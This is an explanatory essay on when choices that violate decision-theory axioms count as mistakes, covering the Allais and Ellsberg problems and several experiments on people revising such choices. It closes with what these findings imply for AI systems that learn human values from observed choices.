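# Do informed people revise their biased choices, and what this means for AI systems that learn human values

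## When is a biased choice a mistake?

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they should choose if they want their choices to be consistent with one another. Its standards are short, general rules that most people agree with when they read them, but the same people then break them. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) points out that experimenters have recorded such violations for at least six decades but have said rather little about how to interpret them. A person who breaks a rule may have made a mistake, or the rule may poorly describe what that person wants. The difference matters to economists because they give advice and design policy, and it now matters to builders of AI systems that learn what people want by watching them choose.

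The standard case dates from May 1952, when the French national research centre held a symposium on risk in Paris. The American statistician Leonard Savage came to present a set of rules for rational choice under uncertainty. Over lunch, the French economist Maurice Allais, who thought the rules too strict, asked him to make some hypothetical choices between gambles. Savage's answers broke one of his own rules. He later thought the problem through again, reversed one answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) retells the story of the lunch in detail.

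Historians are unsure exactly which gambles Allais put to Savage. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, did not find the famous pair in the conference proceedings. Allais published it in a memoir he worked on that summer. But Savage printed a version in his book, credited it to Allais, and recorded his first reaction to it.

### The Allais problem

Savage (1972), in the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, sets out two situations, each with two gambles.

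In Situation 1, Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.

Situation 2:
- Gamble 3 pays $500,000 with probability 0.11, and otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4 pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, and otherwise nothing.

Many people pick Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as Savage did. This pair of choices is called the Allais pattern. In Situation 1, Gamble 1 guarantees a large fortune, and even a small risk of ending up with nothing seems too great to take for a chance at a larger one. In Situation 2, the chances of winning are nearly equal, so the bigger prize looks better.

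It conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility, which represents how much the person values that outcome. It values a gamble by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. The person should choose the gamble with the higher total. Utility doesn't have to rise in proportion to dollars, so the theory allows for caution. For example, a person can consistently choose a sure $500,000 over Gamble 2, which pays $695,000 on average.

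Choosing Gamble 4 as well is what causes the trouble. Write U for utility. A preference for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 means that U($500,000) is greater than 0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.89 U($500,000) + 0.01 U($0). Subtract 0.89 U($500,000) from both sides. Then write out the preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 in the same way and subtract 0.89 U($0) from both sides. The two choices come down to this:

Gamble 1 over Gamble 2: 0.11 U($500,000) > 0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.01 U($0)

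Gamble 4 over Gamble 3: 0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.01 U($0) > 0.11 U($500,000)

The two lines compare the same two quantities but with the inequality reversed, so no assignment of utilities can satisfy both, however cautious or greedy the person is.

Savage needed more than algebra to change his mind. He pictured the gambles as a lottery in which one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
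|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the winning ticket is anywhere from 12 to 100, the choice within each situation makes no difference: both gambles in Situation 1 pay $500,000, and both in Situation 2 pay nothing. Only tickets 1 to 11 matter, and for those tickets the two situations are identical. Each time the question is whether to give up a sure $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage consulted his own taste and found that he would keep the sure money. He therefore stayed with Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, though he admitted that his original choices still attracted him. (Whether the table settles anything is in dispute, partly because one can assign the prizes to tickets differently, with the same probabilities,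 so that the two situations no longer match.)

The rule behind this reasoning is the sure-thing principle, under which outcomes that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Savage's illustration, which Dietrich and colleagues discuss, is a businessman wondering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. The counterpart for lotteries with stated probabilities is called independence. If a person prefers one lottery to another, mixing each with a third lottery in the same proportion should not change the preference. Mongin warns that the two rules are not mathematically equivalent, and that people at the 1952 meeting, including Allais, tended to conflate them.

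Savage was uneasy about the word "error" because preferences are subjective and, in one important sense, cannot be wrong. He illustrated the sense in which they can be wrong with a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the bill to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling beside the total. Then he asks himself whether he would spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car. He certainly would not, so he concludes that he was about to make a mistake. Savage also accepted that reflection could count against the sure-thing principle. He wrote that anyone who thinks hard about the gambles and still wants both Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 must abandon or modify the principle.

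### Errors of belief and departures in preference

The Allais pattern is a bias in the psychological sense, a systematic departure of choice or judgement from a stated standard. Calling it a bias doesn't settle whether the standard is right for the person. Here the standard is the sure-thing principle, which is an axiom, a general rule that choices should satisfy. Another axiom is transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A person endorses an axiom when they accept that their choices should follow it, and revises a choice when they change it after new information, an argument or a second look. Savage endorsed the sure-thing principle, made choices that broke it, and then revised them to fit.

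Some biases concern belief, and beliefs can often be checked against a right answer. Dietrich and colleagues give the example of someone who adds 11,866 to 14,977 and gets 26,853 instead of 26,843. This is a mistake whatever the person's preferences, and the person, who was trying to follow the rules of arithmetic, would agree. Misjudging a probability when the relevant frequencies are available is the same kind of mistake. But people may lack the data to put a particular number on some probabilities, such as the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa's example of the chance that the American president six years from now will be a Democrat. Declining to name a number in such a case is not a mistake of this kind.

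A preference may have no correct answer to check it against. Allais did not think his prudent chooser had miscalculated. On Mongin's reading, he offered the gambles as an argument about how a rational person may choose, and he had two reasons for thinking the pattern acceptable. The first was that certainty is especially valuable to a very prudent person, who may reasonably choose the larger average prize when no option is certain. The second, which directly contradicts the sure-thing principle, was that the parts of a gamble affect one another's value. For example, the value of an 11 percent chance of a fortune depends on whether the other 89 percent pays the same fortune or nothing.

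Another French participant, Georges Morlat, made the point at the same conference with higher stakes. In his first problem, the safer option carries a 1 percent chance of the guillotine and the riskier one a 2 percent chance. In his second, the chances are 49 and 50 percent. In both problems, the riskier option also offers an even chance of a million francs, while the safer one offers 2,000 francs. Many of the people Morlat asked took the safer option in the first problem and the riskier one in the second, which violates expected utility theory just as the Allais pattern does. Morlat did not find them unreasonable. It is hard to name a fact they got wrong, so if they made a mistake, it must be by some standard of their own.

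### Gilboa's test

In *Questions in Decision Theory*, Gilboa (2010) defines a way of behaving as irrational for a person if they would want to change it after having the analysis of it explained to them, and as rational if they would be content to carry on. Gilboa sums this idea up as "robustness" in *Models in Decision Theory and Economics*.

Regret counts as a sign of irrationality only if the explanation that prompts it gives a theoretical argument and no new facts. For example, someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and regret this when a theorist points out the cycle. A gambler who regrets a bet because it lost has learned a new fact, the outcome, so that regret is not a sign of irrationality.

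Gilboa wants to use the test to decide whether theorists should teach an axiom that people break or replace it. If people want to change their choices after learning the axiom, teaching it helps them by their own standards. If they don't, the theory has failed as advice as well as description and needs to be revised. Gilboa thinks most people who fall for framing effects, in which the wording of a problem changes the choice, can be brought to see that they decided wrongly. He is less sure about the independence axiom and wants evidence to settle the matter.

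Gilboa also describes an awkward case in which two people, A and B, both choose the Allais pattern, and a theorist explains the independence axiom to them. A understands the explanation and wants to change. B doesn't understand it and sticks with the original choice. By the definition, A was irrational and B was rational, so a person can count as more rational because they understand less. Gilboa accepts this drawback of making people the judges of their own choices.

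The test is hard to use on real people because persistence can come from a considered view or from confusion, and the two look alike to an observer. Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that the person would not keep after understanding the full implications of the axiom and of their own choices. Under this definition, B's choice could still be a mistake if B kept it out of confusion, so somebody has to find out what B understood. A's change of mind needs a check as well, because people sometimes revise their choices to please whoever is explaining the axiom.

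Gilboa and several co-authors later split the notion in two. A decision is objectively rational if one could convince any reasonable person that it is right, and subjectively rational if nobody can convince the decision maker that it is wrong. Correct addition meets the objective standard, which is stricter. A preference for the sure $500,000, taken by itself, can meet at most the subjective standard, and the same is probably true of most choices that people care about.

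### What people can do about a conflict

Someone who endorses an axiom and then sees that their own choice breaks it can change the choice, drop the axiom, do both, or do neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave the people in their experiment all four options and made none of them the default. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, offered similar options and classified each violation in a simple grid according to the person's final response.

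| | Accepts the rule in the end | Rejects the rule in the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice now fits the rule** | Mistake | No clear reading |
| **Choice still breaks the rule** | Kept inconsistency | Intentional violation |

Savage belongs in the top left. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) provides examples for the bottom right. It describes situations in which many reasonable people neither follow Savage's axioms nor wish to, yet still behave in a deliberate and orderly way. The top right is an odd place to finish, because a person's new choice there follows a rule they have given up. The rule can hardly be the reason the new choice is better.

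Kept inconsistency is the hardest of the four to interpret. The person may not have noticed the conflict, or may have noticed it and thought it not worth resolving. Some people may accept the rule in general but want an exception in this case. Nielsen and Rehbeck also suggest that a person may regard an axiom as a description of their inner judgement, separate from what they choose. Under a strict application of Gilboa's test, the choice is rational because the person keeps it, even though they still say that choices should obey the rule it breaks.

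### Why a value learner needs the distinction

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, statements or feedback and then acts on what it inferred. If it assumes that every choice reflects what the person wants, it will act on people's mistakes too. Treating every choice that violates an axiom as a mistake will instead lead it to overrule people like Morlat's respondents, who may have meant what they chose. The system can't apply Gilboa's test just by observing choices, because someone has to explain the analysis to the person and hear their response.

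We can also know that a person's choices are inconsistent without knowing which one to correct. Savage could have satisfied his own theory by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Dietrich and colleagues make the same point about a person who picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. At least one of those choices has to change for the person's preferences to be transitive, but transitivity doesn't determine which one.

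Suppose a savings assistant is learning how much a client who earns $4,000 a month wants to save. The assistant describes a plan that will cut her monthly pay by $200, and she turns it down. A week later it describes the same plan as one that lets her keep 95 percent of her pay now and receive the rest, with any returns, when she retires. This time she accepts. The assistant can be sure that her two answers conflict, but it doesn't yet have grounds to enroll her or leave her out. She may have refused because the word "cut" alarmed her, or accepted because "95 percent" made her overlook $200 she needs for rent. Splitting the difference at $100 a month would give her a plan she has never considered. If the assistant shows her the two descriptions side by side and asks again, she may settle on one answer and be glad of the correction. She may also agree that they describe the same plan and still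 want to refuse it under one description and accept it under the other.

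## Do people change choices that break rules they accept?

Savage changed his choice to fit the sure-thing principle, a rule he had come to Paris to present. Most people have never heard of it. To learn whether they would do the same, an experimenter has to find out which rules they accept, which of those they break, and what they do when they see the conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck collected this information from 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

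### Rules that choose on a person's behalf

People may agree to any sensible-sounding rule if agreeing has no consequences, so Nielsen and Rehbeck presented each rule as a procedure that could make a choice for the person and affect her earnings. For example, someone might accept transitivity, then choose lottery A over B and B over C. At the end of the session, the rule could pick A over C for her, and her earnings could depend on that choice. If she rejected the rule, she would choose between A and C herself. The lotteries paid between $0 and $30, but people saw only colored circles in their place when deciding whether to accept a rule, so they had to decide whether they wanted it in general.

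Besides transitivity and independence, the experiment covered four axioms:

- Consistency: someone who picks A over B picks A again when the same pair comes round.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A when only A and B are on offer.
- First-order stochastic dominance: if lottery A gives at least as good a chance as lottery B of beating any sum you care to name, and a better chance for some sums, the person picks A.
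- Branch independence: if two lotteries have a part in common, swapping that part for another in both of them doesn't change the choice.

A person might accept these rules because she dislikes making decisions, or because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each real axiom with a "control axiom" that reverses its conclusion. The control for transitivity, for example, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. They also included six meaningless rules to help disguise the pairing.

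Between 82 and 90 percent of people accepted each real axiom. Only about 11 percent accepted a given control, so most people weren't agreeing to whatever they were shown.

Everyone then made 33 lottery choices designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. In one example, a black lottery offers a 20 percent chance of $10, a gray one a 40 percent chance of $6, and a white one a 20 percent chance of $7. White is worse than black because it offers the same chance of a smaller prize. Adding white can make black look better, so a person may pick gray when only black and gray are available but pick black when all three are. This breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives.

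In the last stage, each person saw the conflicts between her choices and the rules she had accepted, one at a time. For each conflict, she saw the rule, the lotteries she had chosen, and a short explanation of what she would have chosen under the rule. She could revise her answers or leave them alone, and the revised answers could also determine her pay.

People's lottery choices conflicted with the real axioms 468 times. People changed the lottery choice to fit the axiom in 47 percent of these conflicts, dropped the axiom in 13 percent and left the conflict as it was in 37 percent. In the remaining 3 percent, they changed both or made changes that still broke the axiom.

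| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the axiom | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The overall figure of 47 percent is a share of conflicts, and one person could contribute several. About four in ten conflicts involved stochastic dominance, so that axiom has a large effect on the overall figure. If each axiom counted equally, the figure would be about 57 percent.

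It is tempting to read the table as a ranking of how much people care about each axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck advise against this, because they picked the questions to produce violations and some violations may cost a person more than others. Stochastic dominance shows the problem. It was the most popular axiom of the six, yet people corrected their choices least often when they broke it. As Herweg and colleagues point out, the questions worked rather like optical illusions. One of them offered this pair:

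- Lottery A: a 10 percent chance of $2, a 5 percent chance of $16 and an 85 percent chance of $19.
- Lottery B: a 5 percent chance of $2, a 5 percent chance of $3 and a 90 percent chance of $19.

B is more likely than A to pay $19 and less likely to pay only $2, and the two are equally likely to pay $16 or more, so it is hard to think of a taste that would make someone want A. A looks better when the two are compared line by line, because $16 is more than $3 and the other prizes match. In about half of the dominance conflicts, people kept both the axiom and the choice that broke it, and many of them probably hadn't understood the explanation.

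People also revised fairly few of the choices that broke independence or branch independence. Like the dominance rule as the experimenters presented it, both axioms require people to think about lotteries made by mixing other lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck could not tell whether people cared less about these axioms or had more trouble seeing how they had broken them.

Fatigue probably explains at least some of the inconsistencies people kept. People left 31 percent of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise a violation of a given axiom and 40 percent the last time, a difference small enough to be chance. In a separate version of the experiment, which charged people $1 to reject a rule and gave them more conflicts to review, the share rose from 33 to 65 percent.

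Nielsen and Rehbeck also didn't ask people to reconsider choices that already fit the axioms, because they worried about tiring participants further. Without such placebo revisions, the experiment can't show how often people would change an answer just because someone invited them to.

### Two answers on one screen

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed people two of their own answers together and asked whether the answers should match. They never asked people to accept a rule, and they included placebo revisions.

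The participants, 596 Cornell students, imagined choosing between a safe and a risky retirement investment at age 35. In one version, the safe investment gave them $100,000 a year to spend in retirement. If they chose the risky one, a coin toss determined which of two further choices they faced at 50. If the toss went well, they could take either $150,000 a year or an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000.

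The students saw these decisions in seven formats. A risky plan might appear as one coin toss followed by another, or as a single list of final amounts with their overall chances. Under an axiom called reduction of compound lotteries, this difference should not affect the choice. Benjamin and colleagues divided the independence axiom into simpler parts like this one because they hoped people could see the point of each part without a lecture.

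When two of a student's answers conflicted, the student saw both and was asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. The student could keep both answers, change one or change both. About half of the prompts were placebos, in which the two answers already agreed. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0 percent of the conflicting pairs they saw and 1.9 percent of the placebo pairs.

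So people don't change their answers just because they have the chance. The placebos are less useful for ruling out a desire to please. A student with conflicting answers read that she had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, which hints that something has gone wrong. A student with matching answers read only that she had chosen the same option twice. Benjamin and colleagues later wished they had written "and" instead. They also noted that matching options had the same letters in different formats, which may have suggested that the answers ought to match.

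Over the two sessions, inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of those possible. The median student began with six inconsistencies and finished with one. Intransitivities, in which a student chose A over B, B over C, and C over A within one format, fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent.

The fall in intransitivities is weaker evidence of revision than it looks. Students who had chosen in a circle could either rank the options or decline to, and completing a ranking automatically removed the circle. The average number of circles per student dropped from 1.1 to 0.1 in the first session, but was back up to 0.8 at the start of the second. Before making their choices, students also read about a game-show winner who preferred the first prize to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, and more than half said they could imagine feeling that way.

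Violations of one axiom, irrelevance of counterfactual choices, did not decline. Under this axiom, people should make the same choice at 50 whether or not they also had to decide at 35 to pass up the safe investment. Students broke it in 13.9 percent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. Perhaps people who have just turned down a guaranteed income judge later gambles against it. Benjamin and colleagues tested a simple model of this idea, which predicts that people will take more risks after giving up the safe option, but they found about as many shifts toward caution as toward risk. Some students may have had a good reason to treat the two situations differently, but the experiment did not identify it.

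If revision brings people closer to a settled preference, their final answers in the two sessions should agree more than their first answers did. Agreement rose only slightly, from 68.1 percent for first answers to 72.2 percent for final answers. Most students faced different amounts of money the second time, which could explain part of the remaining disagreement. But even among those who faced the same amounts, agreement was only 77.7 percent. Consistency improved much more within sessions than between them.

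The students' own explanations were mixed too. When they revised an inconsistent pair, they said in 45.7 percent of cases that they had made a mistake the first time. In another 38.4 percent, they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted, which is different from discovering what they had wanted all along. When they kept different answers, the most common reason, given in 56.8 percent of cases, was that the situations were different. About a quarter of the time, they said some of the options were equally good to them.

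All of these choices were hypothetical. Each student received $40.25 per session whatever she chose, so she lost no money by answering carelessly or going along with a hint. Benjamin and colleagues accepted this because small real gambles reveal little about how people feel about risks to their retirement income. The Ohio State students played for real money, but never for more than $30.

### Would people follow any rule they had picked?

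A person who has accepted a rule and then learns that she broke it may change her choice just to keep her word. The control axioms, which are deliberately silly rules, can be used to test for this because some people accepted and then broke those too. If they corrected their choices just as often to fit the control axioms, the corrections would be little evidence of the real axioms' appeal.

In their pooled data, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that when people resolved a conflict between a rule and a lottery choice by changing one of them, they changed the lottery choice 79 percent of the time for real axioms and 36 percent of the time for controls. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reviewed 86 papers that cite Nielsen and Rehbeck's study and found that 55 use it as evidence that violations are mistakes or that people will revise them.

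Bayle and colleagues reran the original analysis and got the same numbers. But they objected to the way it treated several conflicts from one person as if they came from different people, and to the extra weight it gave to axioms with more questions. They instead calculated, for each person and each axiom, what share of the violations the person had corrected by changing the lottery choice. The pooled result survived. When they took the axioms separately, though, people corrected significantly more for the real axiom than for its control in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. (With the original method, branch independence passes as well.)

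The original counts show how much evidence lies behind each comparison.

| Axiom | Changed the choice to fit the axiom | Changed the choice to fit its control |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% of 63 conflicts | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Consistency | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
| Branch independence | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
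| Stochastic dominance | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

For consistency, the 43 percent in the last column is three conflicts out of seven. There were so few conflicts because only about 5 percent of participants had accepted the control rule, that they should reverse their own choices, so hardly anyone could break it. Branch independence has eight control conflicts. In both cases the real axiom did better than its control, and the difference may have missed statistical significance just because the control group was tiny. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge this problem for consistency and call for a larger sample. Even their positive result for irrelevant alternatives compares 35 people with 13.

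The finding for independence is much better supported. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested that axiom in an online experiment with 500 people. Participants' choices conflicted with the axiom 471 times and with its control rule 216 times. People changed the lottery choice in 31 percent of the conflicts of each kind. They also dropped the two rules at about the same rate.

Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for results like this, and a low correction rate is consistent with both. People may understand the independence axiom and reject it, as Allais did, or the axiom may be too complicated for them to see how they broke it, even with the rule and their choices in front of them.

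The online experiment included a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people check a tempting first answer. Among people with below-average scores, 36 percent changed their lottery choices to fit independence and 17 percent dropped the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27 percent changed their choices and 30 percent dropped the axiom. If better reasoning led people to find the axiom convincing, we would expect high scorers to change their choices more often than low scorers. Some of the people who changed their choices may therefore have been deferring to the rule. However, people who changed their choices decided faster than those who dropped the axiom, which is typically a sign of a clear preference. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat these patterns as suggestive.

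In March 2025 Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only the irrelevant alternatives axiom. They registered their analysis in advance and altered some of the lotteries so that each conflict had its own solution. The earlier result held, but the effect was much smaller. People who broke the real axiom corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent for the control rule. On the same measure, the figures in the original laboratory data were 71 and 17 percent. The gap between real and control rules was about half a standard deviation, compared with 1.3 in the laboratory.

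One reason may be that many participants weren't paying close attention. Some 51 percent accepted the control rule, compared with 12 percent in the laboratory. Under that rule, a person who likes A best of three options must choose B over A when the third is removed. If someone would accept both a rule and its reverse, we learn little about what she wants from her acceptance, and she has little reason to correct her choices later. The 21 percent figure may therefore understate how often attentive people would correct this kind of violation, but we can't treat the 78 percent in the first table as a general estimate either.

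### How 70 percent of violations became intentional

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original design favored the axioms because it presented them alongside absurd rules, which made them look especially wise, and showed participants no reason to break them. They ran a modified version at the University of Bonn with four of the axioms: stochastic dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence.

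They dropped the control axioms and the meaningless rules. They called the axioms "choice assistants", partly because they thought that German students might feel obliged to obey a "rule", and explained them with flavors of ice cream. They also chose lotteries in which a person might break an axiom to avoid regret. For half of the 237 people in the main experiment, a table displayed how the outcomes lined up. The rest read the same information as text. Here is one of the choices, with the probability of each column at the top:

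| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lottery 1 dominates because it has a 42 percent chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only 38 percent, while both have a 20 percent chance of €30. But if the last column comes up, a person who chose Lottery 1 gets nothing and knows that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. Someone who dreads that regret might knowingly give up a slightly better chance of €9 to avoid it. People who answered the dominance question from Ohio State had no such reason to choose the dominated option.

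At the revision stage, everyone reviewed all of their choices, including those that already fit the axioms, and saw the choices relating to each axiom together. The screen showed what the assistant would have picked but did not point out any conflict.

Acceptance of the axioms was lower and more varied than at Ohio State. It ranged from 83 percent for stochastic dominance to 40 percent for branch independence, which 82 percent had accepted in the earlier experiment. Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as intentional if the participant rejected the axiom and kept the choice, and as a mistake if the participant accepted the axiom and corrected the choice. Of the violations that fit either class, 69.6 percent were intentional and 30.4 percent were mistakes, a reversal of the earlier experiment's main result.

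Those percentages leave out many of the violations. The 237 people each dealt with four axioms, which makes 948 cases, and in 380 of them the person's first choices broke the axiom. The published percentages imply that 167 of the 380 (44 percent) ended as intentional violations and 73 (19 percent) as mistakes. The other 140 (37 percent) could not be clearly classified as either.

The two experiments also covered different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to those who had accepted the axiom beforehand. Herweg and colleagues included everyone, and most of the people they classed as intentional violators had turned the axiom down at the outset. Including them makes sense for measuring how many violations are deliberate, but they had not broken a rule they accepted, so their choices don't show what someone in Savage's position would do.

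When Herweg and colleagues excluded them, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. It fell from 45 to 13 percent for stochastic dominance and from 91 to 63 percent for branch independence. Classification therefore explains much of the reversal, but some disagreement remains. The next table includes only people who had accepted the axiom beforehand and who resolved the conflict, and it gives the share who did so by correcting their choices. The Ohio State figures are calculated from the first table.

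| Axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 58% | 87% |
| Transitivity | 93% | Just over half |
| Consistency | 100% | Just over half |
| Branch independence | 100% | 38% |

The comparison is rough, since the first column counts single conflicts and the second counts people, and both have few observations for branch independence. Even so, the order of the axioms is reversed. Stochastic dominance had the lowest share of corrections at Ohio State and the highest in Bonn. How strongly people hold the axiom can hardly explain this difference by itself. The Bonn students saw a plainer statement of the rule, without mixtures of lotteries, and faced different questions.

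The display seems to have mattered less than Herweg and colleagues expected. The table and the text produced similar results. The researchers also gave the same lotteries to another 112 people in the bare format used at Ohio State, which listed prizes in order but didn't show how one lottery's outcomes corresponded to the other's. Nobody violated stochastic dominance in that format, because the list made the better lottery obvious. For the other three axioms, between 71 and 87 percent of the clear-cut violations were still intentional. If people were acting to avoid regret, they did so just as readily when they couldn't see which outcomes they might regret.

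Several other differences could explain the rest of the disagreement: the missing control axioms, the new explanations, the choice of lotteries, the gentler wording and the grouped revisions. Herweg and colleagues changed all of these at once, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each one contributed.

### Where the results agree

Accepting an axiom did not make people noticeably better at following it. At Ohio State, people broke axioms they had accepted in 30 percent of the relevant questions and axioms they had rejected in 24 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In the new online experiment by Bayle and colleagues, the rates were 18 and 19 percent. In Bonn, people made at least one choice that broke the axiom in 41 percent of cases where they had accepted it and 39 percent where they had rejected it. (The Cornell students never had to accept a rule in advance.)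 An observer who saw only the lottery choices could have learned almost nothing about which axioms each person wanted to follow.

People also rarely abandoned choices that already followed the rule. The Cornell placebos showed this directly, and the Bonn figures imply much the same. A person's first choices followed the axiom in 568 cases, and their final choices broke it in only 7 of those. Since people were free to change anything on the screen, the corrections they made when their first choices broke the axiom were more than random second thoughts.

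People usually did not correct their choices after a single prompt. At Ohio State, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 percent of conflicts. The Cornell students revised 46 percent of their inconsistent pairs but fixed 73 percent of their circular choices. The average was 21 percent in the new online experiment and 19 percent in Bonn, where the figure counts only people who accepted the axiom in the end. The experiments asked different questions and counted revisions differently, so an average across them would mean little. In every experiment, though, some people corrected their choices and others saw the conflict but kept theirs.

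None of the four studies gave people a written argument for breaking an axiom. The experimenters stated the rule or showed the conflict, and anyone inclined to keep a choice had to come up with their own argument for it.

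## Do arguments, repetition or a second look change choices?

In other experiments, the experimenters supplied the arguments themselves. For *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (1968), MacCrimmon gave business executives choices that tested whether they followed the rules of decision theory, then discussed their answers with them. According to Bayle and colleagues, early experiments of this kind suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct choices that violate it. But the samples were small, little or no money depended on the answers, and the experimenter often guided the discussion. Executives who changed their answers may have done so because they were persuaded, or to be polite to the experimenter.

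Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, used written arguments instead of conversation. Their 29 subjects first made a pair of Allais-type choices. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read an argument for it, and those who had followed it read an argument for Allais's side. When everyone chose again, most still broke the principle. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the group was so small that three people changing their minds would move the result by about ten percentage points.

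### Bets with unknown odds

Slovic and Tversky also used a problem that Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black and yellow in a proportion you don't know. You draw one ball, and you choose between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
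| Bet II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people pick Bets I and IV, the two whose odds they know. Bet I wins on exactly 30 balls and Bet IV on exactly 60, while Bet II could win on any number from 0 to 60 and Bet III on any number from 30 to 90. Ellsberg used "ambiguity" to mean a shortage of reliable information about how likely the outcomes are, and economists now call the preference for avoiding it ambiguity aversion.

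Choosing I and IV breaks the sure-thing principle. A yellow ball pays the same under both bets in each pair, so under the principle it should not affect the choice, and someone who picks I should also pick III. No set of probabilities fits both choices either, because picking I over II implies that red is more likely than black, and picking IV over III implies the opposite.

Ellsberg tried problems like this on his colleagues and reported their reactions. The economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson followed the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak violated them "cheerfully, even with gusto". Howard Raiffa tended to violate them, felt guilty and went back to analyze the problem further. Savage, who had corrected his answer to Allais's problem, this time wanted to keep a choice that violated the axioms, though Ellsberg wrote that he had been reluctant to test him again.

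These are anecdotes about a few experts, and Ellsberg gave no counts. They are useful because Savage's choices can't plausibly be explained by a failure to understand the axiom. In Slovic and Tversky's experiment, too, most violations in the Ellsberg problem persisted after participants were given the argument against them.

### What 147 people did with an argument

Humphrey and Kruse (2024) reran the Allais part of the experiment with more people and real money. They recruited 147 volunteers through the University of Osnabrück and ran the sessions online. Each person made 30 choices between lotteries, two of which were the test problems. In both, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever lottery the person chose, so under the sure-thing principle only the first 25 tickets should matter. The other 28 choices came from older experiments and were a check on the online setting. People's answers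 to these showed the expected violations of expected utility in 9 of 12 comparisons.

Each person then saw their two test choices again, next to an argument for choosing differently. They read that this was the view of some economists and that nobody had to follow it. Then they made both choices again. One of the 32 choices, drawn at random, determined the payment, which averaged €13.05 including a €5 fee for taking part.

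A person can break the principle here by showing the Allais pattern or its reverse, which is choosing the riskier lottery in the first problem and the safer one in the second. Humphrey and Kruse knew of no argument for the reverse pattern. This table, calculated from their counts, shows people's initial and final choices.

| First choices | Argument they read | People | Ended following the principle | Ended with the Allais pattern | Ended with the reverse pattern |
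|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the principle | Allais's | 87 | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| Broke the principle | Savage's | 60 | 32 | 19 | 9 |
| Everyone | | 147 | 86 | 50 | 11 |

Before the arguments, 60 people broke the principle, and afterward 61 did, or about 41 percent both times. Sixty-five people switched, but the total barely changed because 32 moved toward the principle and 33 moved away from it.

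Savage's argument persuaded 32 of its 60 readers (53 percent), while Allais's persuaded 31 of 87 (36 percent), a statistically significant difference. Humphrey and Kruse nevertheless judge Allais's argument more persuasive, because 31 people moved from following the principle to the Allais pattern and 16 moved the opposite way. That difference is also statistically significant, but it doesn't account for more people having read Allais's argument.

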